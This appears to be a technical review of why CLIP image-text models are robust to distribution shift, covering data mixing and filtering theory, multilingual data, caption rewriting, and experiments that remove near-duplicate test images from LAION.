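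Examples from the first test set have direction θ₁ and ratio r₁. The classifier is right when y(x · θ̂) is positive. This quantity has mean θ₁ · θ̂ and standard deviation ‖θ₁‖‖θ̂‖/r₁. It is a sum over many coordinates with independent noise, so it follows a nearly normal distribution, and the probit of the accuracy is the mean divided by the standard deviation:

probit(acc₁) = r₁ cos(θ₁, θ̂)

When there are many dimensions, the random error in θ̂ is almost perpendicular to θ₁. It makes θ̂ longer but hardly changes θ₁ · θ̂, so

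probit(acc₁) ≈ K · r₁ cos(θ₁, θ), with K = ‖θ‖/‖θ̂‖

More examples or a better training method make the error smaller and K larger. When the error is much larger than θ, K is close to r√(n/d)/ξ, as in the formulas of the previous section. K is the same for the second test set, so it cancels from the slope of the trend, which is

cos(θ₂, θ) · r₂ / ( cos(θ₁, θ) · r₁ )

This is Theorem 1 of Nguyen and colleagues.

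Now suppose the training set contains n_A examples from source A and n_B from source B. The direction of the combined data is the weighted average

θ̄ = (n_A θ_A + n_B θ_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Putting θ̄ into the slope formula in place of θ gives

slope of mixture = w · slope of A + (1 − w) · slope of B

w = n_A (θ₁ · θ_A) / ( n_A (θ₁ · θ_A) + n_B (θ₁ · θ_B) )

If each source is at least somewhat useful for the reference test, w is between 0 and 1, and the mixture's slope lies between those of its sources (Theorem 2).

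The linear model also explains why ensembles behave like models trained on mixed data. Averaging the outputs of two linear classifiers is the same as using one classifier with averaged weights, so mixing the outputs is equivalent to mixing the data. Neural networks aren't linear, and for them this equivalence is an experimental finding. The theory also covers only two classes, and it predicts that all trends meet at the accuracy of random guessing. Nguyen and colleagues checked their trends only for models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet, well above chance.

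### A worked example

Suppose all the directions lie in a plane, all the vectors have length one, and the noise is equal everywhere. The reference test points at 0° and the shifted test at 60°. Source A points at 10°, so its slope is

cos(60° − 10°) / cos(10°) = 0.643 / 0.985 ≈ 0.65

Source B points at 25°, closer to the shifted test, and has a slope of 0.90. An equal mixture of the two points at 17.5°. To compare them fairly, we assume each has enough training examples to reach 75% accuracy on the reference test. We multiply the probit of 75%, which is 0.674, by each slope and convert the result back to a percentage to get the accuracy under shift.

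| Training data | Direction | Slope | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10° | 0.65 | 67% |
| Equal mixture | 17.5° | 0.77 | 70% |
| Source B | 25° | 0.90 | 73% |

The mixture is 3 points better than A and 3 points worse than B. However, A is closer to the reference test, so reaching 75% takes fewer examples from A than from B. With a small training set, A could be more useful even though it is less robust.

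### Different meanings of "diverse"

We can largely reconcile these results with the view that CLIP is robust because its training data are diverse. To do so, we need to distinguish the variety of images within a source from the number of sources and from how well the data suit a particular test.

A single source can be very varied, as LAION is, with images from a huge number of websites. Mixing YFCC into LAION adds a second source but lowers the share of images that help with ImageNet-R. A source can also suit one test and not another. RedCaps, for example, suits ObjectNet.

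A mixture's robustness is also diluted only in comparison with its best source. YFCC models are more robust than ImageNet models, so a mixture of YFCC and LAION is still well above the ImageNet trend. A mixture is a poor choice only if a better source is available and we know which test matters.

In practice, we often don't know which shift a model will face. Suppose that source A has slopes of 0.9 and 0.5 on two shifted tests, source B has 0.5 and 0.9, and an equal mixture has 0.7 on both. At 75% reference accuracy, A scores 73% and 63% on the two tests, while the mixture scores 68% on both. The mixture has a much better worst score than either source alone and a slightly better average (68.2% against 68.0%).

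In the linear theory, the weight w depends on the reference test but not on the shifted one, so a mixture's average slope over several tests can't exceed that of the better source. Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring each source separately on several test sets and taking more data from the better sources, instead of sampling equally from everything available.

The boundaries of a source are also arbitrary. LAION is a mixture of websites, so by the same theory, models trained on some parts of it should be more robust on a given test than models trained on the whole. Filtering is a way to look for those parts.

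### When mixing makes models more accurate

Mixing sources can still produce a better model, because accuracy depends on more than the trend. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for designing image-text datasets, compares five of the same sources alone and combined, with two amounts of training. The table gives percentage accuracy for the single source with the best ImageNet score and for all five combined.

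| Training examples, counting repeats | Data | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | Conceptual 12M | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 12.8 million | All five sources | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 128 million | LAION | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| 128 million | All five sources | 37.1 | 28.5 |

Repetition probably explains the difference. The sources contain 10 to 15 million pairs each, so a model that trains on 12.8 million examples sees few repeats even with a single source. With 128 million examples, a model trained on LAION alone sees each pair about nine times, while a model trained on the combined set sees each pair only about twice because mixing replaces repeats with new examples.

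We can test whether mixing also makes a model more robust by comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A model trained on a mixture of Conceptual 12M, LAION and Shutterstock scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 27.8% under shift. A model trained only on Shutterstock photographs had the same ImageNet accuracy but scored 20.9% under shift, while one trained on LAION images with machine-written captions scored 35.5% on ImageNet and 35.1% under shift. The mixed model was much more robust than the Shutterstock model but much less robust than the LAION one, as we would expect if the choice of sources matters more than their number.

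Adding sources to a large dataset raised accuracy in one case and lowered it in another. *DataComp* starts from 384 million web pairs selected by a CLIP model. Training on these pairs gave 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 47.4% under distribution shift. Adding the five smaller sources, with each pair repeated eight times, raised these scores to 62.4% and 52.0%. Adding COYO, a collection of 700 million pairs from Common Crawl, instead of the smaller sources lowered the original scores to 56.1% and 47.2%.

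Captions can also come from several sources. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports that mixing web captions with captions enriched by a vision-language model raised ImageNet accuracy from 37.6% to 40.2% and accuracy under distribution shift from 29.7% to 32.7%. Both scores rose by similar amounts, so the gain may again be mostly in general accuracy.

### Adding data in other languages

OpenAI and many later developers trained CLIP on English captions only. Images with captions in other languages are in effect another large data source. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only a third of image-text pairs in a raw web crawl are English. Yet English pairs form the majority after standard filtering, because the filtering models match English captions to images more reliably.

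The researchers took 128 million raw web pairs and translated all the captions into English. They used the same filtering model to select the best fifth of the pairs, once with the original captions and once with the translations. About two-thirds of the images were the same in both selections, but the share with captions originally not in English rose from 42% to 57% when the translations were used. They trained a small CLIP model on each set with the same amount of computing power. GeoDE, in the last column, contains photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, and the score is for the region with the lowest accuracy. All scores are percentages.

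| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | Average under shift | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 23.6 | 66.6 |
| Selected with original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| Same images, captions translated | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 25.2 | 66.8 |
| Selected after translation | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 27.5 | 70.9 |
| Both selections together | 51.2 million | 33.6 | 28.0 | 72.5 |

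Translation alone made the model worse, probably because it introduced errors. The improvement came from selecting different pairs after translation, and using both selections worked best. The improvement on ImageNet is surprising because about half of its pictures come from the United States and Great Britain.

The new pairs differ in both images and text. A simple classifier distinguished images with English captions from images with non-English captions 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues kept the images selected after translation but replaced their captions with machine-written ones, ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, so the images may not be enough on their own. However, the captioning model was trained on little non-English data and may have described unfamiliar scenes badly.

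The researchers did not fit trends, but their scores allow a rough check on effective robustness. Training ten times longer on the pairs selected with original captions raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.6% to 42.3% and accuracy under shift from 26.0% to 34.5%, or about 0.8 points for each ImageNet point. The model trained on both selections scored 33.6% on ImageNet and 28.0% under shift, close to the 27.6% expected from a line through those two results. After the longer training, it scored 45.6% on ImageNet and 36.9% under shift, compared with an expected 37.1%. The multilingual data made the model more accurate but hardly changed its effective robustness on these test sets.

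With more training, global data can reduce ImageNet accuracy. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each from Google's WebLI collection. One training set had only English captions, and the other had captions from all languages, translated into English. They also mixed the two sets in different ratios. The table gives zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet and on a set of landmarks from 84 countries, with the average of the two added for comparison.

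| English set : global set | ImageNet | Landmarks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| 5 : 1 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 58.4 |
| 1 : 1 | 69.7 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| 1 : 5 | 68.9 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Global only | 68.2 | 49.5 | 58.8 |

A mixture has the best average here, but its lead over the global set is smaller than the normal variation between training runs. Its advantage over English-only data is clearer, and the 5:1 mixture gains 2.6 points on landmarks with almost no loss on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues got a similar result by training on the global set and then briefly on the English one.

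The size of the training budget may explain why global data helped on ImageNet in one experiment and hurt in the other. The small English set had only 16 million pairs, which the model saw eight times each, so data in other languages added new examples. WebLI contains far more English data, and global examples mostly replaced English ones.

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers trained a large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, on image-text pairs from the web, with the text in its original language. In one run, they increased the total number of pairs seen in training so that the model saw as many English examples as the English-only model did. The table gives results on the same two kinds of test, in per cent.

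| Training data | Training examples | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4 | 52.8 |
| Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 |

On both tests, the model trained on the worldwide mixture scored between the models trained on only its English or only its non-English part with 13 billion examples, and above both with 29 billion. A smaller model, ViT-L/14, still lost 0.7 points on ImageNet with 29 billion worldwide examples. Chuang and colleagues attribute this loss to the model's limited capacity.

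## Can filtering select training data that makes models more robust?

Filtering a web crawl could keep the parts that produce the most robust models, which would raise accuracy under distribution shift by more than the existing trend predicts.

### Filtering with CLIP scores

LAION used a small CLIP model from OpenAI to check whether captions from Common Crawl matched their images. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity of its image and text embeddings, which is the dot product in CLIP's loss before division by the temperature. The first version, LAION-400M, excluded every pair with a score below 0.3. LAION-2B kept pairs with English captions and scores above 0.28. *DataComp* applied this second rule to 12.8 billion web pairs and kept only 1.3 billion.

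It was unclear at first whether such a filter would produce a good training set. A trained model may reject useful pairs that it cannot match and keep useless ones that score well. For example, images that contain written text tend to score well (*Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, 2024). The filter's weaknesses might also limit any model trained on its output. But early models trained on LAION were comparable to OpenAI's, and Nguyen and colleagues tried to explain this with the linear model they had used for mixtures.

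### The filtering theorem

In this model, the training examples have direction θ and Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. A pretrained linear classifier θ_F acts as the filter. It keeps an example x with label y with a probability proportional to

h( yx · θ_F )

where h is any function that never decreases, so examples that agree more with the filter are at least as likely to survive. A fixed threshold like LAION's is one such function. Averaging yx over the surviving examples gives the new classifier.

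The theorem assumes that every model does worse on the shifted test than on the reference test, so a slope closer to one means more robustness. If the filter has a higher slope than a model trained on the unfiltered data, then

slope(unfiltered) < slope(filtered) ≤ slope(filter)

Filtering with a more robust model therefore moves the slope towards the filter's slope and never past it. (The function h must not be constant, or the filter would only be taking a random sample.)

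The proof reduces filtering to mixing. Noise at right angles to θ_F has no effect on an example's score, so filtering leaves the average in those directions unchanged. Along θ_F, the filter favours larger values, so the average increases. The expected direction of the new classifier is

θ + c θ_F, with c > 0

We would get this direction by adding a second data source that has the same direction as the filter, and by the mixing theorem, its slope lies between the other two.

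In the earlier example, source A points at 10° and has a slope of 0.65. Suppose the filter points at 25°, with a slope of 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Keeping the highest-scoring 30% of examples raises the average score by c = 1.16. The new direction is about 18°, with a slope of 0.78. At 75% accuracy on the reference test, accuracy under shift rises from 67% to 70%, compared with 73% for the filter itself. Keeping only the top 1% raises the slope to 0.83.

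The theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes and assumes the filter has the correct label for every example, whereas a CLIP filter has only the caption, which may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues don't regard the theorem as a full justification of LAION's method. They also did not test the theorem's main condition, that OpenAI's CLIP has a higher slope than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl data.

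### Changing only the filter

DataComp makes this condition testable. It collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images, and drew smaller pools at random. For each pool size, it fixed the encoder, the training settings and the number of training examples, so only the choice of pairs varies.

DataComp compared several filters. The text filter keeps English captions that contain the name of a class from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The image filter sorts images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP embeddings and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. The CLIP-score filter keeps the 30% of image-text pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores highest. Applying both the image and CLIP-score filters to the largest pool produced the dataset DataComp-1B.

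Scores are in per cent. The shifted average covers the usual five test sets and ImageNet-O, which tests whether a model can tell that an object belongs to none of the ImageNet classes. The last column, which is not from DataComp, shows the shifted average expected at each model's ImageNet accuracy, based on a straight line on the logit scale through the two unfiltered models.

| Pool | Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average under shift | Expected |
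|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | None | 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 37.8 | – |
| 1.28 billion | Text | 317 million | 56.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| 1.28 billion | Image | 293 million | 57.2 | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| 1.28 billion | CLIP score | 384 million | 57.8 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| 1.28 billion | Image and CLIP score | 140 million | 63.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 |
| 12.8 billion | None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.2 | – |
| 12.8 billion | LAION-2B's rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
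| 12.8 billion | CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| 12.8 billion | Image and CLIP score | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

Every filter improved accuracy, by as much as 17 points on ImageNet, but none beat the expected score under shift by more than 0.3 points. The image filter scored 1.8 points below expectation on the smaller pool, probably because it selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's. The expected scores are rough because they come from a line through two models with different encoders. But DataComp's own plots also show models trained with many different filters following a single trend, which lies above the trend for ImageNet-trained models.

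OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has the same encoder as DataComp's largest models and trained on about as many examples. It scores 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% under shift, only 0.4 points above the line for unfiltered data. On average, it barely meets the theorem's condition, so we would expect filtering with this model to improve robustness little. Filtering could still produce larger gains on individual test sets.

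The filters clearly improve data efficiency. A model trained on a random tenth of a pool of 128 million pairs reached 10.7% on ImageNet and 9.5% under shift, while one trained on the tenth with the highest CLIP scores reached 19.8% and 18.3%. Such strict filtering may also help robustness a little. A model trained on all the pairs that a language detector marked as English had about the same ImageNet accuracy, 20.0%, but reached only 17.5% under shift. However, filtering this strictly lowers accuracy, as a model trained on the top 30% reached 27.3% on ImageNet and 23.0% under shift.

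### Selecting pairs by their captions

A filter doesn't have to be a trained model. OpenAI had built its own dataset by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, reconstructed this procedure and applied it to Common Crawl. Their method, MetaCLIP, has three steps:

1. Build a list of 500,000 entries from WordNet and Wikipedia, including common words, word pairs and article titles.
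2. Keep only the pairs whose captions contain at least one entry. About half of the English pairs passed, which left a pool of 1.6 billion.
3. Balance the entries by sampling, so that common ones do not dominate.

If an entry e occurs in mₑ captions, the third step selects each of them with probability

pₑ = min(1, t / mₑ)

where t is 20,000. A pair survives if at least one of its entries selects it, so its chance of survival is

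1 − Πₑ (1 − pₑ)

The word "photo" occurs in 54 million captions, and each has a probability of about 0.0004 of being selected for that word. A caption that matches only "photo" will almost certainly be dropped, but one that also names something rare will be kept. Balancing has a large effect because just 16,000 entries, those with more than 20,000 matches, accounted for 94.5% of all matches.

The final dataset has 400 million pairs. With a fixed number of training examples, a ViT-B/32 reached 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet using raw English pairs and 60.8% using 400 million pairs with matching captions. Balancing raised this to 65.5%. Training on the whole matched pool, which was four times as large, gave only 61.9%. These ImageNet scores don't show how balancing affects robustness.

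Xu and colleagues report a score on each shifted set for the finished datasets. The averages below cover the usual five sets, without ImageNet-O. Effective robustness is calculated with the baseline formula of Crabbé and colleagues. Accuracies are in per cent and effective robustness is in points.

| Encoder | Training data | ImageNet | Average under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
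| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million | 63.3 | 48.7 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 407 million | 62.9 | 48.7 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | MetaCLIP, 400 million | 65.6 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 75.6 | 71.4 | 36.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 407 million | 72.8 | 63.2 | 30.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, 400 million | 76.2 | 71.9 | 36.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion | 79.2 | 76.1 | 37.7 |

With the larger encoder, the model trained on MetaCLIP's data and OpenAI's model are equally robust, although the MetaCLIP model scores 5.4 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.3 points lower on ImageNet-A. With the smaller encoder, the MetaCLIP model's effective robustness is almost 3 points higher than that of OpenAI's model.

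The comparison with LAION is better evidence that selection can affect robustness. Both datasets contain about 400 million English pairs from Common Crawl, but the larger MetaCLIP model's effective robustness is 5.7 points higher. Nearly half of its lead in average accuracy comes from ImageNet-A, where it scores 66.4%, compared with 46.5% for the LAION model. LAION's CLIP-score filter may remove pairs that are hard for the filtering model to match, which could matter most on a test set of difficult photographs. The crawls may also differ in quality. When Xu and colleagues applied their method to DataComp's pool, a billion pairs gave results no better than 400 million from their own pool.

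Balancing captions does not necessarily balance the images, because captions leave out much of what the images show. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) therefore proposes grouping similar images and sampling from the groups, in addition to selecting data by its text, as MetaCLIP does.

### Training a better filter

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of a new model trained on the data it selected. They used many CLIP models to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and trained a new model on each selection. One filter was about 30 points less accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's models but selected equally good data.

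The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. The researchers trained filters on 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, then replaced more and more of these with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own accuracy declined gradually, but with even a small share of unfiltered data in their training, the datasets they selected were only slightly better than unfiltered ones. This result concerns ImageNet accuracy, so it doesn't test the theorem, which depends on the filter's robustness.

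The best filter in *Data Filtering Networks* is a ViT-B/32 that started from OpenAI's weights, was trained on 357 million pairs with human-checked captions, and was then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioning datasets. Keeping the 15% of DataComp's largest pool that this filter ranked highest gave the dataset DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B scored 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% under shift, compared with 79.2% and 67.9% for DataComp-1B. For a model with 81.4% on ImageNet, the line through models trained on unfiltered DataComp data would predict about 71% under shift. The filter therefore improved both accuracies but did not lift the model above that line.

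Training a model on ImageNet often destroys its robustness. Fang, Jose and colleagues tested whether using ImageNet to tune the filter does the same. They trained three ViT-B/16 models using the pool of 1.28 billion pairs: one on data from a filter that they had not tuned on ImageNet, one on data from a tuned version, and one on the untuned filter's data plus ImageNet itself. The last two columns are calculated from the models' scores in the same way as in the MetaCLIP table.

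| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned filter | 62.4 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 25.7 | 51.0 | 26.1 |
| Tuned filter | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 53.9 | 25.4 |
| Untuned filter, plus ImageNet | 75.7 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 27.2 | 53.0 | 18.1 |

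Tuning the filter improved accuracy on every test set and left effective robustness almost unchanged. Adding ImageNet to the training data raised ImageNet accuracy much more, but reduced effective robustness by 8 points and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R. The tuned filter selects only from web images, which remain varied even when it selects more of those that resemble ImageNet.

More recent work has aimed for higher accuracy with less data or compute. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) trains the filter with a weighted version of the CLIP loss. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a collection of 32.7 million images. A ViT-B/32 trained on it reached 61.5% on ImageNet using about a twentieth of the training compute of the model trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, which reached 63.4%. The data-curation company DatologyAI reports that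 models trained on its selection from DataComp's pool beat MetaCLIP and DFN models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. None of these accuracy gains is evidence of greater robustness, and ImageNetV2 is a poor test of differences between data sources.

### Rewriting the captions

Filtering changes the images and the text together, but replacing only the captions would show whether better text alone makes a model more robust. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) used BLIP2, a captioning model, to generate new captions for DataComp's images. Many of the original captions, such as "Image Not Found", were useless for training. The new ones matched their images better, with an average CLIP score of 0.251 compared with 0.208, but they were less varied.

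Variety in the captions was important. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on human-written captions improved its score on a standard captioning benchmark, but reduced the number of different three-word sequences in a million of its captions from 2.7 million to 2.0 million. CLIP models trained on the fine-tuned model's captions scored 22.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% for those trained on the original BLIP2's captions.

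Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, one trained on web captions (27.3% accuracy) and one on BLIP2 captions (27.5%). The BLIP2 model did slightly better on the shifted test sets. But each model was trained on the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, and these scores depend on the captions, so the images probably differed too. In another experiment, the researchers kept the images fixed and the new captions improved retrieval scores by more than half, but retrieval doesn't test robustness to distribution shift.

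The gains on ImageNet also shrank as the pool grew. Adding BLIP2 captions to the data selected by DataComp's best filter raised accuracy by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues suspect that the variety of generated text grows more slowly than the dataset.

The earlier results also leave it unclear how machine-written captions affect robustness. DataComp's model trained on recaptioned LAION images did much better under shift than the mixed-source model, but their training sets differed in images as well as text, and HQ-CLIP's gain may have been mostly in general accuracy. A convincing test would be to train one model on original captions and another on rewritten captions for the same images, then compare them under shift at equal ImageNet accuracy.

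## Did the training data contain near-copies of the test images?

CLIP might do well on sketches and other renditions because its training data contained almost the same pictures. The images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R differ from ImageNet's photographs, but they may closely resemble some of the hundreds of millions of web images CLIP trained on. If a model has trained on a test image, or on one very like it, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model can handle new kinds of images.

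### Early checks for copies

OpenAI looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data and described the results in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. For each of 35 test sets, it compared accuracy on all the images with accuracy on those with no match in the training data. The median share of images with a match was 2.2%. Leaving out the matched images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest effect was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the images had matches.

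A copy of a test image may help only if its caption gives the answer. In the test set with the most copies (21.5%), the task is to identify where a photograph was taken, and the copies raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. OpenAI found that the copies' captions often did not mention the place.

OpenAI could not check how many copies its search had missed among 400 million images. The matched images may also have been unusually easy or hard. In one video test set, for example, many were plain black frames. Leaving the matched images out of the test also can't show how the model would have performed without training on the copies.

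To measure how much near-copies of test images affect accuracy, researchers have to remove them from the training data and train again. *LiT* (2021), which introduced a way to train a text encoder to match a frozen image encoder, removed 2.6 million training images that duplicated test images, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.2%. However, the experiment did not cover renditions, and the image encoder had been trained on data that was already free of such duplicates.

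### Near-duplicates in LAION

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for near-copies in LAION-400M, which is public. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings from a CLIP image encoder, and counted pairs above 0.95 as near-duplicates. The table shows how many test images have a near-duplicate in each training set. The last column gives the share of test images whose closest match is in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet's training set.

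| Test set | Test images | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M | Near-duplicate in ImageNet | Closest match in LAION-400M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 70 | 1,336 | 16.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 24 | 10 | 39.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 297 | 104 | 87.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,553 | 18 | 97.9 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 5 | 10 | 47.4 |

LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A 3.1% overlap is too small to explain CLIP's robustness. Even if a model recognised all of those sketches only because it had trained on the copies, they would add at most 3.1 points to its accuracy, and OpenAI's CLIP beat a ResNet-101 by 35 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

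The last column is more worrying because it shows that, for almost every sketch, LAION-400M has a closer match than any ImageNet training image. Even a match that isn't a copy, such as a different drawing of the same breed of dog in the same style, could make the test image much easier to recognise.

### Accuracy rises with similarity

CLIP is more accurate on test images that have close matches in its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped the sketches by their similarity to the nearest LAION image. Accuracy was 35% for sketches with no close match (a similarity of about 0.38) and 69% for those with a near-duplicate. The pattern was the same on the other test sets.

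This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches caused the higher accuracy. Sketches with close matches on the web probably tend to show common objects drawn conventionally, and a model might classify them more accurately even without those matches.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) attributes CLIP's robustness to natural shifts at least partly to overlap between the training and test data. The researchers removed test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that supplied part of OpenAI's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on a synthetic test set. This analysis has the same problem, because the researchers did not retrain the model and the remaining ImageNetV2 images may simply have been harder.

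Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP. To reduce the compute needed, they first removed images that were very similar to others in LAION-400M. This left about 200 million images (LAION-200M) and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 0.8 points. They then removed the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set. Accuracy on that test set fell much more than when they removed the same number of images at random.

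The removed images were not simply the best in LAION, since removing them improved accuracy in several cases on two sets of digits, which look nothing like ImageNet's pictures. But cuts this large also remove many images that aren't near-copies. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) used the same method to remove 50 million images similar to a wider range of test sets, and accuracy again fell substantially. The model was still more accurate on concepts that appeared more often in the remaining data, so close matches can't be the only reason that common concepts are easier.

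Removing the images least similar to the test sets barely reduced accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore built a subset a quarter the size of LAION-400M by keeping the 100 million images most similar to the six test sets in the table. A model trained on this subset averaged 50.7% on those sets, the same as one trained on LAION-200M and close to the 51.1% for all of LAION-400M. A model trained on the same number of images, chosen by a general method for removing redundancy that did not use the test sets, averaged 43.7%. The subset built from similar images is useful for research into what makes CLIP robust, but the accuracy of a model trained on it is not a fair test of generalisation because the researchers used the test images to choose the subset.

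### Removing only the closest matches

The main experiment removed far fewer images. Its aim was to make LAION no more similar to a test set than ImageNet's training set is. The procedure had five steps:

1. Calculate s(x, t), the similarity of training image x to test image t, from their CLIP embeddings.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set. Its similarity becomes the limit for that test image, m(t) = max s(x, t), where x ranges over ImageNet's training images.
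3. Remove every LAION image for which s(x, t) is greater than m(t) for at least one test image.
4. Add ImageNet's training images, with template captions. Each test image then has a closest match exactly as similar as its closest match in ImageNet.
5. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the result.

Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a lighthouse is a photograph with a similarity of 0.6. A LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.7 to the sketch must be removed, but one with a similarity of 0.55 can stay unless it is too similar to another test image.

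Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for each test set separately and then for all six together, using a ViT-B/32. The table gives the main results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Test set used for removal | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 59.70 | 72.90 | 50.21 | 43.99 | 23.33 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 59.52 | 69.35 | 44.78 | 44.12 | 22.70 |
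| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 59.60 | 69.48 | 46.92 | 45.08 | 23.44 |
| All six | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 58.61 | 67.88 | 44.12 | 44.39 | 22.15 |

Removing the 8.3 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set from 50.21% to 44.78%. Removing the 5.7 million images closest to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set from 72.9% to 69.48%. For each of the other four test sets, removing the closest images, fewer than 400,000 per set, changed accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose slightly, which is evidence against Wang, Jia and colleagues' explanation.

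Close matches therefore help with renditions, but they account for only a small part of CLIP's robustness. The baseline trend predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68.34% on ImageNet. Without the close matches in its training data, CLIP still scored about 30 points above the trend, down from about 36, so the matches accounted for roughly 15% of its effective robustness on sketches.

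The result for ImageNet-R is similar. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.2% on ImageNet and 39.8% on ImageNet-R. The CLIP model was less accurate on ImageNet but almost 30 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, even without the closest matches.

When the training data did not include ImageNet's photographs, removing the closest matches to the test images lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 43.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.6% to 68.3% on ImageNet-R. Adding those photographs therefore did not cause the results above.

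Removing images for one of these two test sets also hurt accuracy on the other. Removing the images for ImageNet-Sketch hurt accuracy on ImageNet-R as much as removing those for ImageNet-R did, partly because the two groups overlap. They would total 14.1 million images if they had none in common, but the removals for all six test sets totaled only 12.4 million, so at least 1.7 million images must be in both. The removed images may also have taught the model something about drawings in general, as well as helping it with the test images they resembled.

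### Can CLIP find its own near-copies?

The procedure uses CLIP embeddings to decide which images are similar. OpenAI had tried this in its own search for copies and found two kinds of error. Images of different objects with similar descriptions, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of the same species, often had almost perfect similarity. Two copies of a picture with fur or stripes could have surprisingly low similarity if different software had resized each one. OpenAI therefore trained a separate network to match pictures with altered versions of themselves.

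Wrongly flagging images as near-copies is fairly harmless in the removal experiment. The procedure then removes too many images, so the true effect of near-copies could be even smaller than the measured one. Missed copies are more serious because they stay in the training data and could still help the model. They also make the count of near-copies uncertain.

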